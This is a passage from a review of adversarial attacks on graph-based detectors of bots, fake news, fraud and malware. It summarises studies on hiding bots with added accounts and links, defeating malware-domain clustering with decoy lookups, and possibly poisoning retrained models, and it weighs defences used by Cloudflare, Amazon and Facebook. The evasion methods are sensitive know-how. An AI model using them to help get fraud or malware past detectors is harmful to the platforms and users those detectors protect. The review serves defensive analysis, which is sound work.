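Few of the errors counted in the low figures may have been caused by the attack, because these rates include every target that the detector gets wrong afterwards, and the detectors already misclassified 12% to 20% of stories on clean data. The GCN results are more convincing. The same method also made the GCN classify 89% of the true GossipCop targets as false, compared with 22% for random shares.

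Wang, Dou and colleagues report that crowd workers do the most damage for a given budget. They increased the budget by adding accounts, but a crowd worker makes five new shares and a bot makes one, so comparing them by number of accounts favours crowd workers. On Politifact, where the full allowance was 100 new shares for either kind of account, the table shows no consistent advantage for crowd workers.

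The attack also kept the accounts' features fixed, although the detector derives them from past posts. If a real account suddenly shared several new stories, its features would change as well as its links.

### One new account to hide a bot

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *My Brother Helps Me*, tried to hide a bot on Twitter by adding one account with one link. The new account follows the target bot or one of its neighbours, which usually requires no one's consent. The attacker can download the network but has no access to the detector, so the attack uses a substitute GNN that distinguishes kinds of link.

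The new account also has to pass as human. The attack first computes the most useful internal representation, then converts it into account details within set limits. The account must have no followers, be at most 100 days old, and contain no text. These limits make it easy to create, because the attacker doesn't have to buy followers or wait years for the account to mature.

On Cresci-2015, an older dataset, all four detectors classified about 95% of the target bots as human after the attack. On the more recent TwiBot-22, the rate was 94.0% for a GCN and between 73.7% and 89.4% for three GNNs that handle several kinds of link. On average, the detectors flagged at most 12.9% of the new accounts as bots, but this figure varied widely between runs.

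It is unclear how much of this success is due to the attack, because the paper doesn't report how many of the targets the detectors missed beforehand. Two control experiments on TwiBot-22 add to this doubt. Choosing the new link at random worked almost as well as optimising it. Giving the new account a copy of the target bot's representation, instead of an optimised one, lowered the success rate from 94.0% to 86.0% against the GCN but barely changed it against two of the other detectors. Optimising the representation mainly helped to disguise the new account, since the detectors flagged 27% to 39% of the accounts with copied representations.

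*RoBCtrl* (2025) also treats the bot detector as a black box, and assigns each type of bot its own budget and risk tolerance. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) uses language models to simulate whole networks of bots with realistic links. GNN detectors reached F1 scores of 60% to 70% on these networks, compared with 85% to 95% on older datasets. Because the simulated networks are a harder test set rather than an attack on a fixed detector, the drop doesn't measure how easily an existing bot could evade detection.

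### What decided success

Attackers could usually find cheap edges, so the price of an edge mattered less than one might expect. For example, fake accounts can link to one another, a bot can follow another bot, and a fraudster can make a few small payments. But most of these studies measure only the fraudster's costs or only the income. Wang and Gong add up the cost of an attack but not the income from it, while Dou and colleagues estimate the income but not the cost of acquiring 100 elite accounts. Frankart and colleagues come closest to a full comparison by relating transaction costs to the proceeds of fraud.

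As on citation networks, targets with many neighbours were harder to attack. With 20 changes per account, Wang and Gong had the least success on Facebook, the densest graph. With a fixed number of crowd workers, Wang, Dou and colleagues fooled a GCN on 30% of Politifact's false stories with fewer than ten shares, but on only 6% of those with at least 100. A false story is therefore easiest to hide soon after publication, before many people have shared it.

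Class imbalance has no clear effect in these results. About 1% of the insurance claims were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the Yelp reviews, yet before any attack the GCN missed far more of the fraudulent reviews than of the fraudulent claims. The datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of imbalance.

False alarms are a bigger problem when fake accounts are rare. On Epinions, the attack by Wang and Gong also raised the share of genuine accounts flagged as fake from zero to 10%. Half the accounts in that graph were fake. If the rate were the same on a network where one account in a thousand is fake, the detector would flag about 100 genuine accounts for every fake one that exists.

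Knowing the detector helped the attacker in some cases but not in others. Attacks on the blockchain detectors transferred poorly between architectures, but on the Yelp reviews, MonTi was more effective against CARE-GNN with a GCN as its surrogate (55.6% missed) than with CARE-GNN itself (31.9%). A weak surrogate can also make the attacker's new accounts easier to detect. When Wang, Nie and colleagues used a GCN as their surrogate on TwiBot-22, the success rates stayed above 74%, but the detectors flagged 67% to 80% of the new accounts.

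Several other findings from citation networks also held for these detectors. Wang and Gong's attack mostly added edges, and random changes were almost useless in their experiment. GraphSAGE withstood attacks better than a GCN in detecting false news, and it did well on Ethereum data.

Direct attacks worked better than indirect ones on citation networks, but not consistently on false news. Having accounts with a clean record share the false story directly worked better against GAT but worse against the GCN and GraphSAGE. The robustness of attention models was also inconsistent. GAT was much harder to fool than a GCN on false news, but its relative GATv2 was the weakest model on Ethereum, so an operator can't choose a robust architecture from results on another kind of data.

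## Evidence from systems in use, and why exposure is growing

At least two large companies have described GNNs they use against real attackers. Their descriptions include accuracy figures and some checks on disguised inputs, but no test in which an attacker deliberately changes the graph. The evidence from systems in use therefore shows more about where GNNs are used than about how well they resist attack.

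### Graph models in production

Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies' sites, uses a GNN to find malicious JavaScript, such as code that steals card details at an online checkout. *How we train AI to uncover malicious JavaScript intent* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes how the detector turns each script into a syntax tree, a graph of the parts of the code. A graph convolutional network then passes data between parent and child nodes, pools the nodes into one list of numbers, and estimates whether the script is harmless, steals card data, mines cryptocurrency or is other malware. Obfuscating a harmless script, which makes it hard for people to read, barely changes its score.

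By March 2026, this GNN was the first stage in checking the 3.5 billion scripts that Cloudflare assesses each day (Cloudflare, 2026). In 2025, Cloudflare had already seen over 99.9% of scripts, so it could reuse their scores and run the model fewer than ten times a minute.

Amazon uses GNNs against fake reviews. Its *Behind the scenes*, which has figures up to June 2024, describes "deep graph neural networks" that analyse relationships to find bad actors or flag suspicious activity for investigators. Amazon checks every review before posting it. It stopped more than 250 million suspected fakes in 2023 and reports more than 275 million for 2024. These totals also include the work of language models, other software and human investigators, so they don't measure what the GNNs contribute.

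The evidence on payment fraud is less direct. Some of Dai's co-authors worked at a payments company, but that doesn't show that the company relied on a GNN. Surveys also show interest rather than deployment. *Use of Graph Neural Networks in Aiding Defensive Cyber Operations* (Mitra, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) discusses research on GNNs for every stage of a cyberattack. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* adds that the architectures at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed.

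Many graph-based detectors are not GNNs at all. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Friend or Faux*, tested one called SybilEdge on Facebook's network. It judges a new account by the people to whom it sends friend requests and by how they respond. Let $\pi$ be the share of new accounts that are fake, and let $r_j^S$ and $r_j^B$ be the probabilities that a fake and a genuine user would choose person $j$. After requests to a set of people $T$, the odds that the account is fake are

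$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{j\in T}\frac{r_j^S}{r_j^B}.$$

Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, and a new account sends requests to three people, each of whom fakes choose twice as often as genuine users do. The probability that the account is fake rises from 5% to about 30%. SybilEdge updates the odds in a similar way for each acceptance or rejection. If one of the three accepts, and that person is eight times as likely to accept a genuine user as a fake one, the probability falls back to 5%. The full method also gives more weight to people whose past behaviour provides more evidence.

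### An attack tested on real network traffic

The closest thing to a field test involved another method that is not a GNN. In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017) attacked their own reimplementation of Pleiades, a commercially deployed system that detects infected computers.

Some malware generates long lists of domain names and tries them until it finds one that its controller has registered. Most of the lookups fail. Pleiades builds a graph that links each computer to the domains it failed to find, groups domains that the same computers looked up, and classifies each group by the letters in its domain names. The researchers ran it on twelve days of traffic from a large US telecommunications company in December 2016. The traffic averaged 262,000 computers and 1.8 million failed domains a day.

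The study covered three levels of attacker knowledge. All three attackers knew the detector's algorithms and settings and had access to its classifier or a good copy, so even the weakest knew more than many outsiders would. Beyond that, the weakest could see only the infected computers and public information. A stronger one also had traffic from a university network with 8,782 computers, and the strongest had the telecommunications company's own data.

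In the first attack, an infected computer looks up one harmless-looking domain for every domain the malware needs. The two sets of domains have identical links, so the clustering can't separate them, and the classifier makes errors on the mixture.

| Clustering method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral clustering, as in Pleiades | 99.6% | 0% |
| Community discovery | 80% | 2% |
| node2vec | 89% | 0.8% |

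*Share of malware clusters classified correctly before and after the weakest attacker added one set of domains, from Chen and colleagues.*

This attack required no further knowledge of the graph. It was also hard to notice, because 91% of the infected computers already ranked in the top 5% for failed lookups. The other 9% became more conspicuous, rising on average from the 70th to the 89th percentile.

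The second attack splits up the infected computers' activity so that fewer of them look up the same domains. The weakest attacker, choosing at random, succeeded about 75% of the time against spectral clustering but couldn't check the result, as an attacker with the university data could. Every configuration that succeeded on the university network also succeeded on the company's larger network, even though only 227 of the university's 210,000 failed domains also occurred in the company's data.

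Simple defences helped a great deal. Retraining the classifier on clusters with added domains restored its accuracy to 98% for both community discovery and node2vec, but caused more false alarms for most malware families. Choosing the clustering settings with the second attack in mind cut that attack's success rate to 25%. With the better settings for spectral clustering, an attacker had to give up 79% of one family's lookups to be sure of hiding it, compared with none under the original settings. Chen and colleagues caution that retraining covers only the kinds of noise the classifier has seen.

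The traffic was real, but the researchers made the changes in recorded data, so no operator could respond. They also found evasion attempts by malware in the same traffic. A family called Pykspa looked up a second set of decoy domains and a list of harmless ones, much as in the first attack. The decoys did not defeat the detector, and they may have had another purpose, such as revealing that an analyst was watching. Other malware added a label to its domain names, and the classifier had low confidence about those names until the researchers retrained it.

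### The incident record

There seems to be no public report of an attacker computing changes to a graph to fool a deployed GNN, but the available searches are old and not specific to graphs. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held over 1,600 reports. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In their conference slides, they reported finding no evidence of incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples.

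The absence of published cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A successful evasion looks like an ordinary harmless item in the operator's records. Operators who discover one have little reason to publish it, and a published report may not use the terms researchers search for. Even an analyst who has the altered item can seldom tell whether the attacker used an algorithm or guessed.

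Incident collections can also make the problem look larger than it is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and notes that academics carried out some of the "real-world" attacks without malice. These cases show that an attack is possible, but not that a criminal would want to use it.

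### Do attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most common targets. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might have been adversarial. The tricks were simple, such as a restyled company name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) or cropping (20), and phishers had used similar methods for decades.

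The researchers conclude that real attackers prefer low-effort methods, but they can't rule out that some used gradients. Their sample also contained only pages for which the detector gave an uncertain result, so it would have excluded any page that fooled the detector completely.

Papers on attacks usually report the number of queries or changed edges but not the attacker's time. In a 2021 competition, four teams got all ten phishing pages past all seven detectors. The winners, a team of two, needed only 320 queries but spread the work over 42 days. A contestant working alone needed 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

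More recent work on intrusion detection largely agrees. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, and describes blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, as more practical than gradient-based attacks.

This is only partly reassuring for graph detectors, because an attacker can exploit a graph without using a model or gradients. Breuer and colleagues describe a "sampling attack" on older detectors that assume fake accounts have few genuine friends. Some fake accounts send many requests, and the rest then contact only the people who accepted. The attack requires only some accounts that the attacker is willing to lose.

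*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) found similar evidence on the Chinese social network Renren, where only a handful of the fake accounts in its sample had deliberately linked to one another. The software used to manage such accounts was advertised as seeking out popular users. Its customers wanted friends, but this behaviour also weakened detectors that look for tight groups of fake accounts.

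Random search can also replace gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one. The intrusion experiments that placed traffic at random and the tests of EvA, a genetic algorithm, show that this can work on GNNs too, although EvA needs far more queries than most operators would allow. Because gradient-based attacks are rare in practice, it makes sense to test simpler attacks on the graph rather than ignore it.

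### Why exposure is probably growing

No one has published a count of deployed GNN detectors over time, so the claim that exposure is growing is based on a few examples and on inference.

In 2026, Cloudflare opened its advanced script protection to customers who sign up online, without a sales agreement. More sites can now depend on the same model, so an attack that evaded it could work on many of them at once.

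An attacker who writes a script also determines its syntax tree, and a spammer chooses which products to review. Attackers have always had this control over malware and spam, but more of these inputs now go to a GNN. Deployed models differ from laboratory detectors and their operators can respond, so it is an inference that the weaknesses found in the laboratory carry over to deployed systems.

Cloudflare trains its GNN on publicly accessible scripts and retrains it as new ones appear. In one round, an early model flagged about 3,000 scripts. Removing near-duplicates left 196 for researchers to label, and they found three that were clearly malicious. Retraining on the 196 scripts halved the false positives. If about 200 scripts can improve a model that much, a few planted ones might conceivably harm it. This too is an inference, and Cloudflare's procedure makes such poisoning harder because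 people assign the labels and major new versions first run alongside the old one without affecting customers.

Retraining can expose a model to poisoning attacks, but it can also protect against evasion attacks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion attacks are especially impractical against models that keep changing, since an attack computed on last month's model may fail on this month's.

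Cloudflare has named the type of network, the software library and the kind of data it uses. An outsider could use these details to train a surrogate, a rough imitation of the system, though without the company's labels. Publishing the design also lets other defenders learn from it, and the 2017 study suggests that keeping the data secret offers limited protection, since a much smaller network was enough to plan an attack.

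Newer attacks tend to require less knowledge of the target system. Researchers have developed some that work with a single query, a few accounts the attacker controls, or no access to the model. Many still require the whole graph, so this trend is clearer in the literature than in what a criminal could do today.

### What still limits attackers

Operators keep much of the graph hidden. Amazon uses sign-in activity, review history and ties between accounts. Unlike the Cora dataset, this data isn't available for outsiders to download. Apruzzese and colleagues call a detector "invisible" when users can't tell whether it acted, when, or why. It is hard to train an attack on the detector's outputs when they are hidden in this way. Hiding the graph helps less against crude attacks, as the weakest attacker's success against Pleiades shows.

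Well-connected targets are harder to attack, but abuse often begins with new accounts that have few links. Facebook removed over 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, most of them within minutes of their creation. Fake accounts that passed the first checks and made connections still made up about 5% of monthly active users that year. Breuer and colleagues designed SybilEdge to detect fake accounts that are less than a week old or have sent fewer than 50 friend requests. A large graph doesn't always protect the operator. In the 2017 study, malware could hide more easily in a larger network because the clustering lost more detail.

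Layers of detection help most when an attacker has to get past all of them. Facebook's spam defences, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe them, check in turn for automation, illegitimate access, abnormal activity and prohibited content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check they failed.

Cloudflare uses a language model to review only the scripts that its GNN flags, and the review can reverse the GNN's classification. This cut false positives from about 0.3% to 0.1% of traffic, but a malicious script gets through if it fools either model. If the GNN catches 95% of malicious scripts and the language model wrongly clears 2% of those, together they catch 93.1%. The security benefit is that fewer false alarms allow Cloudflare to lower the GNN's threshold for flagging scripts. If the GNN then catches 98%, the pair catches 96%. Cloudflare also keeps every script the GNN flags so that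 it can check the language model's decisions later.

Human investigators can use evidence that isn't in the graph. More than 15,000 Amazon employees work against fraud and abuse, and they can inspect products in a warehouse for leaflets that offer payment for reviews. A seller can't hide such a leaflet by changing which accounts post the reviews, but someone has to be suspicious enough to open the box.
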